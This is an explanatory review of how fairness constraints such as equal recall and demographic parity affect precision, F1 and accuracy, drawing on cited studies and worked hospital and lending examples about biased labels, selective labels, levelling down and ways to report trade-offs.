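The p-values do not prove that the loss of precision was zero. Suppose that precision fell by 0.5 points on average over nine periods, with a standard error of 0.7 points. The p-value would be about 0.5, but the 95% confidence interval would run from a gain of 1.1 points to a loss of 2.1 points, or about ten people on a list of 500. The observed changes, under one point in every setting, are better evidence than the p-values that the loss was small. Whether one point is negligible also depends on scale, since it means 5 people in Johnson County and 100 students in El Salvador.

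The result also covers only equal recall in programmes that offer help. A person wrongly chosen for a fraud investigation suffers a real burden, unlike a student who gets support they did not need, so unequal false positive rates may matter more in fraud investigations. Rodolfa and colleagues did not test how equalising those rates affects accuracy.

The cost may also depend on the length of the list. In Johnson County, precision was essentially the same with and without the adjustment at every list length the team tried, but they ran this check in only one setting. In *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) compared fair and ordinary lists of the same length on six data sets, for every length from 1% to 100% of people. The losses below are in percentage points of precision, averaged over all lengths.

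| Data and positive outcome | Base rate | Base-rate gap (points) | Loss, equal opportunity | Loss, demographic parity | Lists with the highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, high income | 24% | 19 | 0.9 | 2.5 | short |
| COMPAS, low risk | 52% | 25 | 1.4 | 2.6 | short |
| Dutch census, prestigious job | 48% | 30 | 0.7 | 2.8 | medium |
| Law school, passing the bar exam | 89% | 20 | 0.3 | 0.5 | long |
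| Celebrity photographs, earrings | 21% | 30 | 0.9 | 6.9 | short |
| Skin photographs, cancer | 14% | 4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | short |

The average cost of equal recall is below one point on five of the six data sets, which agrees with Rodolfa and colleagues. Demographic parity has a higher cost on all of them. But the cost varies widely with list length, and on four data sets it was highest for short lists, the opposite of what Rodolfa and colleagues expected. Goethals and colleagues found that equalising short lists had a low cost only if the base rate was much higher than the share of people selected and the model was good enough. The law-school data fit this description, since nearly 90% of students pass and a short list drawn from either group will consist almost entirely of positives.

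With the perfect predictor for groups C and D, which have 1,000 people each and base rates of 50% and 30%, the effect of demographic parity on F1 depends on the number of places. With 800 places, demographic parity lowers F1 from 1 to 0.875. With 600 places, it does not lower F1, because the bank can flag 300 defaulters in each group. With 1,000 places, it does not lower F1 either, because flagging 500 people in each group catches every defaulter, and any list of 1,000 must include at least 200 repayers.

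More generally, if the programme exchanges j people, F1 can fall by at most 2j/(k + P). When a list covers nearly everybody, few people are left to add, so the performance loss must be small. A small disadvantaged group also limits the exchanges, and Goethals and colleagues confirmed on the Adult dataset that the loss shrank as they removed women from the data. Adding noise to everyone's records also reduced the loss, because a worse model has less precision to lose. Adding noise only to women's records increased it, especially for equal recall.

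Some programmes hand out places continuously on a changing budget, so they cannot settle each group's share in advance. For such programmes, De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-centric fairness*, trained neural networks with a fairness penalty that compares only the highest scores in each group, where the programme might act. On two data sets about customers likely to leave a company, the penalty made the scores much fairer with little loss of performance, but on Adult even a light penalty caused a visible loss. It generally did better than a penalty on all the scores, and its advantage grew as the range of possible cut-offs narrowed. Performance here is the area under the part of the precision-recall curve above the lowest possible cut-off, so the results do not show how F1 changed.

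### When the model knows less about one group

The strongest theoretical objection concerns cases where a model predicts some groups better than others. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, define the price of fairness as the number of positives found by the best list without a fairness rule, divided by the number found by the best list with one. They prove that this price has no upper limit when the rule is equal recall.

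In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 10,000 people, including 100 positives, and a clinic has 100 places. In A, the records can be used to pick out 100 people, 90 of whom are positives. In B, the records don't help distinguish positives from anyone else, so each person has a 1% chance of being one. Because the groups have the same number of positives, equal recall requires finding as many in B as in A. Finding one positive in B takes about 100 places, so almost all the places have to go to B.

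| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Positives found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0.600 |
| Equal recall | 1 | 99 | 2 | 0.013 |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 45.5 | 0.303 |

The loss from equal recall is about 45, and it would keep growing if positives in B were rarer or harder to find. Demographic parity causes a far smaller loss here, although it caused a larger loss than equal recall on every data set that Goethals and colleagues tested. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that when base rates are equal and the model identifies more high-risk people in one group, equal recall gives the other group at least as large a share of places as parity would.

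They prove that *max-min fairness*, which maximises the number of positives found per member of the worst-served group, has the same problem. For two groups with equal base rates, it amounts to equal recall. *Proportional fairness* maximises the sum, weighted by group size, of the logarithm of each group's positives found per member. Under the logarithm, going from one positive to two counts as much as going from 40 to 80. With two groups of equal size and well-calibrated scores, proportional fairness always finds at least half as many positives as the best unconstrained list.

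Their other proposal, *achievable equal opportunity*, measures recall in each group against the number of positives the programme could find if it gave that group every place. The list must find the same fraction of this number in each group. With m groups, and enough freedom in choosing the list, the list finds at least 1/m of the positives that the unconstrained list finds. In the clinic example, the achievable numbers are 90 in A and 1 in B, so the rule gives each group 50 places and finds 45.5 positives. Proportional fairness gives the same split.

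The guarantee is weak when there are many groups, since with ten it covers only a tenth of the positives. It also limits the accuracy loss by allowing a much larger gap in ordinary recall. In the clinic example, the list includes 45% of the positives in A and 0.5% of those in B. Someone in B who needs care may reasonably object to a rule that stops counting people because the clinic's records are too poor to find them.

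Fairness constraints reduced the number of positives found much less in the researchers' simulations than in the worst case. With places for 1% of people, equal recall found about 69% as many positives as the unconstrained list, and proportional fairness about 81%. With places for 15%, max-min fairness found 92% as many and proportional fairness 96%, but the score distributions also changed, so the longer list may not be the only reason for the smaller losses. F1 falls in the same proportion as the number of positives found.

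These results do not contradict the findings from the four public programmes. Rodolfa and colleagues expected larger accuracy losses where the available records are much less predictive for one group. A programme can estimate the loss from past records by comparing the share of positives among the people it would take off the list with the share among those it would add.

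## Does the trade-off remain when labels or data improve?

An intervention lowers F1 when it adds too few positives to the flagged list or removes too many. Researchers count positives using recorded outcomes, called *labels*. If the labels are wrong more often for one group, a measured drop in F1 may not be real, and some researchers argue that such errors explain much of the trade-off.

In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023) describe two kinds of bias in data. *Label bias* means that the recorded outcomes are wrong in a way that depends on group. Their example is a widely used US health care algorithm that used health costs to stand in for health needs. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score. *Selection bias* means that the data contain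 too many or too few people of some kind. The Dutch tax administration's system for finding benefit fraud relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreign nationals more readily than Dutch people for the same offence.

### A hospital with incomplete records

Suppose a hospital predicts which of 2,000 patients, 1,500 in group A and 500 in group B, need follow-up. In both groups, 40% of patients have high-risk records. Of these, 80% need follow-up, as do 20% of the others, so the true base rate is 44% in each group. But the hospital's files list only a quarter of the group B patients who need follow-up, and wrongly mark the rest as healthy.

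In the files, 80% of group A's high-risk patients need follow-up, but only 20% of group B's do. The rule that best fits the files therefore flags group A's 600 high-risk patients and nobody in group B. Under equal opportunity, the model must also flag group B's 200 high-risk patients, which makes recall 73% in both groups.

| | High-risk patients in A only | High-risk patients in both groups |
|---|---|---|
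| F1 on recorded outcomes | 0.730 | 0.686 |
| F1 on true outcomes | 0.649 | 0.762 |
| Accuracy on recorded outcomes | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy on true outcomes | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Both measures fall when calculated on the recorded outcomes and rise when calculated on the true ones. According to the files, only 40 of the 200 newly flagged patients need follow-up, a marginal precision of 20%, but 160 actually need it, which makes the true marginal precision 80%.

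If the files missed half of group B's cases instead of three-quarters, F1 would rise slightly even on the recorded outcomes, from 0.701 to 0.713, while accuracy would still fall. Flagging additional cases raises F1 if the share of them recorded as positive is above half the current F1 score, but it raises accuracy only if that share is above 50%. Because the threshold for F1 is lower, more labels can be missing before F1 falls when it should rise.

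### Simulations and proofs

In *Unlocking Fairness*, a 2019 paper from the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Wick, Panda and Tristan criticise researchers who cite label bias as a reason to build fair models but ignore it when testing those models. Real data rarely include the true outcomes, so Wick and colleagues generated artificial records with both a true label and a possibly biased one. They made the true labels independent of group, an assumption known as "we're all equal".

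They then trained classifiers that differed only in how strongly they enforced demographic parity, and measured performance with F1 because one class was rarer than the other. Fairer classifiers had lower F1 scores on the biased labels but higher scores on the true labels.

Assuming equal base rates makes this result possible but does not guarantee it, since a random classifier also satisfies parity. Wick and colleagues say their conclusions do not apply where the assumption is false.

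Selection bias was harder to overcome. The only fairness method that handled it penalized the gap between groups' average scores on a separate set of people whose outcomes were unknown. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) objected that the method assumes this second set is fair, and that a developer has no obvious way to obtain such data. The reviewer also noted that all the experiments used synthetic data.

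Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when a fairness constraint can recover the best classifier from biased labels. They assume that the best classifier flags the same share of each group and has the same error rate in both, with errors spread evenly. They also assume that the mislabelled positives are a random sample of group B's positives and that data are unlimited. Training with equal opportunity then gives the best classifier for the true outcomes, provided that

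(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

Here r is group B's share of the population, η is the best classifier's error rate, and ν is the share of group B's positives recorded as negatives. For the hospital, r is 0.25, η is 0.2 and ν is 0.75, so the left-hand side is 0.30. If the two groups were the same size, it would be 0, and a model that flagged nobody would satisfy the constraint with as few recorded errors as the best classifier. The constraint works here because group A is large enough that flagging nobody would produce more recorded errors.

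Equal opportunity succeeds because random mislabelling does not change measured recall. In group B, the files list 40 of the 160 positives that the correct rule catches and 15 of the 60 that it misses, so measured recall is still 73%. Equalized odds fails because the unlisted positives that the rule catches count as false positives. The correct rule has a measured false positive rate of 36% in group B and 14% in group A, so it violates the constraint.

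Reweighting also recovers the correct rule here if the developer counts each recorded positive in group B about 6.4 times. It can fail if the files are also missing some of group B's healthy patients. The two errors may then cancel in the recorded base rates, so the developer would see no sign that anything needs correcting.

Blum and Stangl's conclusion that demographic parity also fails under mislabelling seems too strong. Mislabelling does not change who is in the files, so a rule that flags 40% of each group still satisfies parity. In the hospital example, a parity constraint gives the same decisions as equal opportunity. Favier and colleagues also find that parity can work under label bias.

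Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, attribute the problem to the features instead of the labels. They assume that the recorded outcomes are correct but that the features describe one group less clearly, which makes its positives and negatives harder to separate.

For example, suppose half of each group are positives, and the scores of positives and negatives in each group follow separate bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The average positive scores 3 points above the average negative in group A, but only 2 points above in group B. With the most accurate cut-offs, recall is 93% in A and 84% in B, and the error rates are 7% and 16%. Raising B's recall to 93% raises its false positive rate to 31% and its error rate to 19%. If B's records were as informative as A's, both groups would have a recall of 93%, and requiring equal recall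 would not reduce accuracy.

Dutta and colleagues measure this separability with *Chernoff information*, which gives an approximate limit on how low the error rate can go. For bell curves like these, it is one eighth of the squared distance between the averages, or 1.125 for A and 0.5 for B. They prove that when a fair classifier is less accurate than it could be on the given data, there is an "ideal" distribution of the data on which it is both fair and as accurate as possible.

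The proof shows that such a distribution exists, but not that it resembles the real population. A developer therefore needs evidence about how the data became flawed to determine whether a particular loss of accuracy is real.

### Tests with better labels

Few real data sets include both a biased and a better label for the same people. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used one that covers 856 school pupils and contains both people's predictions of how each pupil would do and the pupils' actual results. They trained models on the human predictions, using several fairness methods at different strengths, and tested them against both labels.

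As the models became fairer, their accuracy fell when measured against the human predictions but rose when measured against the actual results. The methods with the better trade-off on the human predictions also had the worse one on the actual results. One possible reason is that a model that closely matches the human predictions also reproduces their errors.

This is the most direct evidence that biased labels can create a trade-off outside simulations. But it comes from one small data set, and the actual results may themselves be biased. Defrance and colleagues measured accuracy and AUC, so the test does not show how F1 changed.

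Where better labels do not exist, researchers can try to construct them. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) imagine a fair world in which a protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, directly or indirectly. They draw a diagram of which variables affect which, then adjust every variable that the attribute affects. One of their two methods finds a person's rank within their own group on each of these variables and replaces the person's value with the value at the same rank in the other group.

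They simulated 25 pairs of data sets, one from a biased world and one from the corresponding fair world. Models trained on the biased data with a stronger fairness penalty had a lower AUC on biased test data but a higher AUC on fair test data. AUC rose on the adjusted test data just as it did on the true fair data, which suggests that the adjustment worked.

The researchers then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 68% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants. Again, a stronger fairness penalty slightly lowered AUC on the original test data and slightly raised it on the adjusted data. When they trained and tested models entirely on adjusted data, the gap in average predictions fell from 19 points to about 1, and AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.72 on the original data.

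The mortgage result is much weaker evidence than the simulation. The adjustment removes differences between the groups from the test data, so a model that predicts smaller differences will fit that data better. The adjusted data cannot be checked against a true fair world, and the result depends on the assumed causal diagram. The outcome is also loan approval, which does not show who would have repaid.

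### When the assumed bias is wrong

The files in the hospital example could also have come from a second hospital, where the records are correct and only 11% of group B need follow-up. The table's rows for recorded outcomes would then give the true results: equal opportunity lowers F1 from 0.730 to 0.686 and sends 160 patients to unnecessary appointments to find 40 who need them. Because both hospitals would have identical files, a developer cannot tell from the files alone which hospital they came from.

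Favier and colleagues derive conditions that can rule out some explanations. If the first hospital lists a random quarter of group B's cases and adds no false ones, no type of patient in group B can have a recorded rate of follow-up above 25%. A recorded rate of 90% for any type would rule out that explanation. Checking such conditions properly requires the exact probabilities for every type of person, which real data do not provide. A more practical test is to re-examine a random sample of patients. Among 100 patients from group B, doctors would expect to find about 44 who need follow-up in the first hospital and 11 in the second.

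A constraint can also do harm when the data are biased in a different way. Suppose every recorded outcome is correct, but half of the group B patients who need follow-up are missing from the hospital's files. For group B, the files then contain 120 high-risk patients, 80 of whom need follow-up, and 270 other patients, 30 of whom do.

An ordinary model trained on these files flags the high-risk patients in both groups, which is the correct rule. In the whole population, it flags 40% of each group. In the files, it flags 40% of group A but only 31% of group B, because most of the missing patients were high-risk. A demographic parity constraint would close this apparent gap by also flagging 36 of group B's 270 lower-risk patients in the files. In the whole population, the new rule would create a real gap, flagging 48% of group B and 40% of group A, and F1 would fall from 0.762 to 0.753.

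Favier and colleagues prove this more generally. If selection bias affects only one group, a model that is fair in the true population will usually show a selection-rate gap in the biased data, so forcing that gap to zero moves the model away from the fair one. In the hospital example, equal opportunity would not have changed the correct rule, because the rule's recall in the files is 73% in both groups.

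They also ran simulations in which group and outcome were independent, then added increasing amounts of each kind of bias. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model against a second one that guesses the group, performed best under label bias but did poorly under selection bias. Reweighing should in theory correct selection bias, but performed poorly. The researchers have no firm explanation and suspect that the weights had little effect on their random forest.

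In Wick and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary model's F1 on biased labels first fell as label bias increased, then rose again when the bias became extreme. By then the recorded outcome depended almost entirely on group, which made it easy to predict. A high F1 on recorded outcomes can therefore mean that the model has learned the bias.

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that when accuracy is measured on such labels, the trade-off is between fairness and past unfairness. They object that much of the literature acknowledges that labels are biased and then treats them as true. But they point out that developers rarely have true labels, and they do not claim that a fairness constraint would reveal them. They advise researchers to state their assumptions about fairness as explicitly as their mathematical ones, then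 check whether the conclusions change under different assumptions. In the hospital example, changing the assumption about group B's base rate reverses the conclusion.

### Outcomes known only for accepted people

Sometimes the labels are correct but exist only for some people, which is called the *selective labels* problem. For example, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases them, and a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan.

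Suppose a lender accepted 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 70 of those 700 defaulted. A new model predicts default for 50 of the accepted applicants, 25 of whom did default, and for 200 of the 300 refused applicants. Its F1 score is 0.42 on the accepted applicants. On all 1,000, F1 would be 0.12 if the 200 refused applicants it flagged would all have repaid and the other 100 would all have defaulted, and 0.87 if the reverse were true.

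*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that useful conclusions are possible even when some outcomes are missing. It measures performance by each group's error rate and fairness by the gap in selection rates. A model is on the frontier if no other model does better on one of these three numbers without doing worse on another. The method checks whether any possible values of the missing outcomes would put the current model on the frontier. If none would, it constructs a single alternative model that lowers both groups' error rates without widening the gap, whatever the missing outcomes are.

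Such a result is possible even though each model's performance is so uncertain. If two models treat the refused applicants identically, they differ only in their decisions about accepted applicants, whose outcomes the lender knows. The missing outcomes then add the same number of errors to both models and don't affect the difference between them. The question also matters in law, since US employers may not use a selection procedure with a disparate impact if a less discriminatory alternative would serve their legitimate interests.

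The method does not cover F1, but the marginal-precision rule gives a partial answer. If a new model flags additional accepted applicants and more than half of them defaulted, F1 rises regardless of how many refused applicants would have defaulted. This is because the rule requires only that the default rate among the newly flagged applicants exceed half of F1, which is never more than 0.5.

The researchers can estimate the frontier itself if outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that among people with the same records, those with known outcomes are no more or less likely to be positives than the others. If the lender accepts a quarter of applicants with a certain kind of record, each accepted one counts four times in the estimate, to stand in for those refused. The method therefore requires the lender to have accepted some applicants with every kind of record. The missing-at-random assumption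 fails if loan officers relied on something not in the records, such as an impression from an interview. Liu and colleagues are still developing the software and have not yet applied the method to real cases.

### Better data without a fairness constraint

If a model performs badly for one group because its records are uninformative, more information could improve both fairness and accuracy. Dutta and colleagues derive a criterion for when additional features make positives and negatives easier to separate. Cooper and Abrams warn that collecting more data is often a form of surveillance, and that the people a developer would need to know more about may belong to groups that the authorities already watch closely.

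*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) tested how extra information affects US property taxes, using data on 26 million home sales. Local assessors estimate what each home is worth and tax it in proportion. When they know little about a home, their estimates tend towards the local average, so owners of cheap homes pay too much and owners of expensive homes too little. The researchers measured unfairness by how far the tax burden shifts towards cheaper homes, and error by the average percentage difference between assessed value and sale price.

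For example, suppose an assessor values a $100,000 home at $150,000 and a $300,000 home at $250,000. The average error is 33%, and the cheaper home's owner pays tax on 150% of its value while the other pays on 83%. With better information the assessor might value them at $110,000 and $290,000. The average error falls to 7%, and the owners pay tax on 110% and 97% of their homes' value.

The study made two such comparisons in separate models for each county. Neither used a fairness constraint.

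| What the researchers added | Counties tested | Significant changes in both error and fairness | Both improved | One improved, the other got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 more property features, to a model with three | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Public census data on the neighbourhood, to current assessments | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

The second comparison is more useful for assessors because it starts from the values they use. Cooper and Abrams's concern about surveillance is less serious here because the census data were already public and described neighbourhoods instead of individuals. The added data did not include race, but average assessments fell in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black.

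Greater accuracy does not guarantee greater fairness even in this setting. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct overestimates, but mostly for expensive homes, so they can make assessments more accurate overall while shifting more of the tax onto cheaper homes.

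Smith and colleagues caution that counties whose assessments are already close to the best achievable might face a trade-off. Their definition of fairness also differs from demographic parity, because a perfectly accurate assessment is perfectly fair by their measure, however much neighbourhoods differ. The study has no F1 score because the outcome is a sale price, a continuous amount with no positives or negatives.

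## How should fairness and F1 results be reported together?

Even with accurate labels and a well-matched comparison, an overall F1 score does not show which group gained or lost from a fairness intervention. In the earlier hospital example with a 2% base rate, 200 of the 10,000 patients in each group need follow-up. Suppose the hospital uses the single cut-off that gives the highest F1, and this catches 100 of the 200 in group A and 80 in group B. The hospital can equalise recall by lowering the cut-off for B or raising it for A.

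| Cut-offs | Recall, A | Recall, B | Patients flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both groups | 50% | 40% | 474 | 0.974 | 0.412 |
| Lower for B | 50% | 50% | 641 | 0.968 | 0.384 |
| Higher for A | 40% | 40% | 405 | 0.976 | 0.398 |

Lowering B's cut-off finds 20 more patients who need follow-up and adds 147 needless appointments. Raising A's cut-off finds no new patients and drops 20 who need follow-up, yet it gives higher F1 and accuracy than lowering B's. A hospital that looked only at overall performance and the size of the gap would therefore raise A's cut-off, even though doing so helps no patient who needs follow-up.

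### Levelling down

Raising A's cut-off is a case of levelling down, since it closes the gap without helping group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, also use the term for cases where every group ends up worse off. They argue that the problem starts with how researchers measure fairness. If the only measure is the difference between groups, a correction can only aim to reduce that difference, whether by helping one group or harming the other. They object that this defeats the field's purpose of improving outcomes for disadvantaged people. They also find that researchers do not currently measure and report what they would need to justify levelling down.

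The simplest remedy is to report each group's recall, precision and false positive rate before and after the intervention, as well as the gaps between groups. In the reweighing simulation described earlier, the recall gap shrank by 8 points, but most of this came from a fall in the minority's recall, which was visible only in the separate figures.

A loss for the better-served group is not always levelling down. When a programme has a fixed number of places, a place lost by someone in that group may go to someone in the other group.

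In *Fairness May Backfire*, Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) compared the best possible classifiers with and without a constraint on selection rates, recall or false positive rates to work out when the constraint makes a group worse off. They treated selection as a benefit, such as getting a loan, and called the group with the higher rate advantaged.

The effect of a fairness constraint depends on whether the classifier may use group membership when it makes a decision. If it may, the constraint never lowers the disadvantaged group's rate and never raises the advantaged group's. Precision moves the other way. In the disadvantaged group it falls or stays the same, because the people added are less likely to be positives than those already selected. Yang and colleagues point out that this can harm the group, because people who get loans they cannot repay damage their credit records, and their defaults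 make the whole group look riskier.

If the classifier is not allowed to use group membership, both groups' rates can fall. This matters in practice because, as Yang and colleagues note, US law bars lenders from basing decisions explicitly on race or gender.

A hypothetical support programme selects from two groups of 1,000 people each. A person's records are strong, middling or weak evidence of need, and the person has a 90%, 60% or 10% chance, respectively, of being a positive. Group A has 300 people with strong records, 200 with middling ones and 500 with weak ones. Group B has 200, 50 and 750. Without a constraint, the programme selects everyone with strong or middling records. A fairness constraint then requires the two groups' selection rates to be within 10 percentage points of each other.

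| Rule | Selected in A | Selected in B | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 50% | 25% | 0.863 | 0.814 |
| Within 10 points, group known | 35% | 25% | 0.848 | 0.770 |
| Within 10 points, group not known | 30% | 20% | 0.838 | 0.735 |

If the programme has data on who belongs to which group, the most accurate solution is to drop 150 people in group A with middling records. Without that data, it has to drop everyone with middling records, because most of them are in A. That includes 50 people in group B, 30 of whom need support. They lose their places because their records look like those of group A, even though the constraint was meant to help group B. Yang and colleagues call such people *masked candidates*.

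Both groups' rates rise instead if all the changed decisions concern people whose records are more typical of the disadvantaged group. The result depends on the population, so a developer has to measure it.

These theorems cover one criterion at a time. Equalized odds combines two. In the earlier three-band example, the bank could satisfy it only by flagging 30 people in group D who were certain to repay. Training methods are also imperfect. If a developer uses separate cut-offs for each group and the disadvantaged group's rate still falls, the theorems suggest that the method fitted badly or the sample was too small.

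### A minimum instead of a gap

A developer can also set a minimum recall for every group instead of a maximum gap. In the opening example, a minimum of 50% rules out raising A's cut-off but allows lowering B's.

Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2026) tested both equal-recall and minimum-recall targets in *OxEnsemble*, a paper on classifying medical images when data are scarce. They consider minimum recall more relevant to clinical work, partly because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies equal recall. A classifier that flags nobody has zero recall, so it would fail any minimum.

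A classifier that flags everybody would meet any minimum recall, so the developer must also maximise accuracy, F1 or another measure that counts false alarms. A minimum can also leave a large gap between groups. With a minimum of 60%, a hospital could keep a model with a recall of 80% in group A and 60% in group B, and patients in B could reasonably complain.

Small samples make a minimum hard to guarantee. A model with a recall of 70% on validation data may fall below 70% on new patients by chance. To be confident of a recall of at least k on the test data, Rystrøm and colleagues calculate that recall on the validation data should be at least

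k + z × √[k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n)],

where m and n are the numbers of positives from the group in the validation and test data, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For a minimum of 70%, the model needs a validation recall of about 85% if there are 50 positives in each set, and about 75% if there are 500. The safety margin usually means more false alarms, so a minimum lowers precision most for the groups with the least data.

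Rystrøm and colleagues reduce this problem by training several classifiers on different parts of the data and deciding by majority vote. Each classifier uses the part it has not seen to enforce the minimum, so no data have to be set aside for fairness alone. On three sets of medical images, this method gave better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than existing methods.

### The Fairea baseline

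A narrower gap is easy to achieve by making a model worse, so researchers need to know whether a fairness method does better than that. Fairea, a benchmarking tool from 2021, provides a deliberately crude comparison. As Chen and colleagues describe it, it works as follows:

1. Take the original model's predictions, choose 10% of them at random and replace them with the majority class. Record the performance and the gap between groups.
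2. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, when everybody gets the same prediction and there is no gap.
3. Plot performance against the gap and join the points into a line.
4. Add the fairness method to the plot and see where it falls.

A method that improves both performance and fairness is a "win-win", and one that worsens both is a "lose-lose". If performance improves but the fairness gap widens, the trade-off is "inverted". If the fairness gap narrows but performance falls, the trade-off is "good" above the line and "poor" below it.

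In the hospital with a 40% base rate, replacing each 10% of predictions with the majority class, "no follow-up", lowers accuracy by about 2.4 points and narrows the 20-point recall gap by 2 points. Closing the gap this way reduces accuracy by 23.5 points in total. Lowering the cut-off for group B closes it with a loss of only half a point, which is a good trade-off.

Fairea's baseline becomes unreliable when the outcome is rare, because a model that flags nobody is then more accurate than the original. In the hospital where 2% of patients need follow-up, the baseline's accuracy rises from 0.921 to 0.98 as its predictions approach flagging nobody, so Fairea rates lowering B's cut-off a poor trade-off. With macro-F1 in place of accuracy, the baseline falls from 0.609 to 0.495 and lowering the cut-off scores 0.546, so Fairea rates it a good trade-off, although F1 on the patients who need follow-up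 drops by a third.

F1 on a single class causes a similar problem. In the 2% hospital, F1 on the majority class rises from 0.958 to 0.990 as Fairea replaces predictions, so the baseline shows no loss of F1 for a method to improve on. Chen and colleagues used Fairea only with accuracy, MCC and the three macro averages because this could happen with any single-class measure. F1 on the minority class instead falls to zero when everyone gets the majority prediction, so any method that closes the gap and finds even one positive beats the baseline's endpoint.

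Researchers often summarise Fairea results as the share of cases in each region. For example, *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024) tests FairHOME, a method for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. The paper reports a win-win or good trade-off in 87.7% of cases and a lose-lose in 3.8%, compared with 6.4% to 29.2% for existing methods. These shares are useful for comparing methods on the same tasks, but a hospital could not use them to work out how much F1 it would lose, since a "good" trade-off can include a loss as large as the one in the 2% example.

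### Plotting a frontier with its uncertainty

A plot of the Pareto frontier covers many strengths of fairness requirement, whereas a single before-and-after comparison covers only one, so the plot lets a reader see how much performance drops with each reduction in the gap.

Wei and Niethammer (2021) describe how to plot the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*. They split the data into training and test sets several times. For each split, they train neural networks with a range of weights on fairness, then measure each network's error and fairness gap on the test set. They plot all the results and keep only the models that no other model beats on both measures.

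The usual penalty, error plus λ times the gap, can miss part of the frontier. Consider three models with these results:

| Model | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 20 points |
| Y | 16% | 12 points |
| Z | 20% | 0 points |

No model here beats another on both measures, but the penalty never selects Y, because Y beats X only if λ is above 0.75 and beats Z only if λ is below 0.33. Wei and Niethammer instead measure how far each model falls short of the best value of each objective, multiply each shortfall by a weight, and choose the model whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest. If a point of error counts twice as much as a point of gap, the larger weighted shortfall is 20 for X, 12 for Y and 20 for Z, so this rule selects Y.

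A developer who can accept random decisions does not need Y. Using X for a randomly chosen half of the people and Z for the rest gives an error of 15% and a gap of 10 points, both lower than Y's. The parts of the frontier that the ordinary penalty misses matter when an organisation cannot justify random decisions.

Keeping only the best points also makes the frontier look better than it is. Ten splits and 20 weights give 200 results, and those on the frontier are there partly by luck. A developer can avoid this by choosing the models on validation data, then plotting their median test results with the range across splits.

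Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, show that a fairness-accuracy curve can mislead when reported without uncertainty. They tested the same model on two samples of the COMPAS data, and one of the resulting curves looked clearly less fair than the other between accuracies of 0.62 and 0.66.

They first train a single neural network on many values of λ, which it takes as an extra input. They can then trace the whole curve by changing λ, without training a new model for each point, which cuts the computation at least tenfold. Finally, they use separate data to put a confidence interval around the smallest gap achievable at each level of accuracy.

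Suppose the interval at an accuracy of 0.83 runs from 4 to 9 points. If a system with that accuracy has a gap of 15 points, a fairer model that is at least as accurate probably exists. If the gap is 6 points, the data give no clear evidence that the system could do better. A gap of 1 point would be surprisingly good and worth checking on new data. The upper end of the interval is more reliable because it is based on an existing model. The lower end depends on how far that model falls short of the best possible one.

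Taufiq and colleagues built the method for accuracy. One of its tools, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a margin of error for any average of yes-or-no results:

√[ln(2/α) / (2n)],

where n is the number of people and 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, the margin is 3 points for the accuracy of a model tested on 2,000 people, but 14 points for recall in a group with 100 positives. The formula does not apply directly to F1, which is a ratio of totals and not an average over people. A developer can use the *bootstrap* instead: draw a new sample of the same size from the test data, allowing repeats, recalculate F1, and do this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

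### A reporting table

The table below applies these points to the hospitals with base rates of 40% and 2%. For each hospital, it compares three versions of the model: the original, the one with a lower cut-off for group B to equalise recall, and the one with the highest F1 and no fairness requirement. Groups A and B have 10,000 test patients each. The ± figures are 95% margins of error that account for chance variation in which patients are in the test data.

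| | 40%: original | 40%: equal recall | 40%: best F1 | 2%: original | 2%: equal recall | 2%: best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, A / B | 40% / 40% | 40% / 40% | 40% / 40% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| Positives in each group | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| F1, patients who need follow-up | 0.772 ± 0.008 | 0.790 ± 0.007 | 0.793 ± 0.007 | 0.260 ± 0.024 | 0.175 ± 0.017 | 0.412 ± 0.041 |
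| F1, other patients | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.852 | 0.958 | 0.917 | 0.987 |
| Accuracy | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.921 | 0.849 | 0.974 |
| Precision, A / B | 84% / 89% | 84% / 73% | 80% / 73% | 14% / 20% | 14% / 8% | 34% / 45% |
| Recall, A / B | 80% / 60% | 80% / 80% | 86% / 80% | 80% / 60% | 80% / 80% | 50% / 40% |
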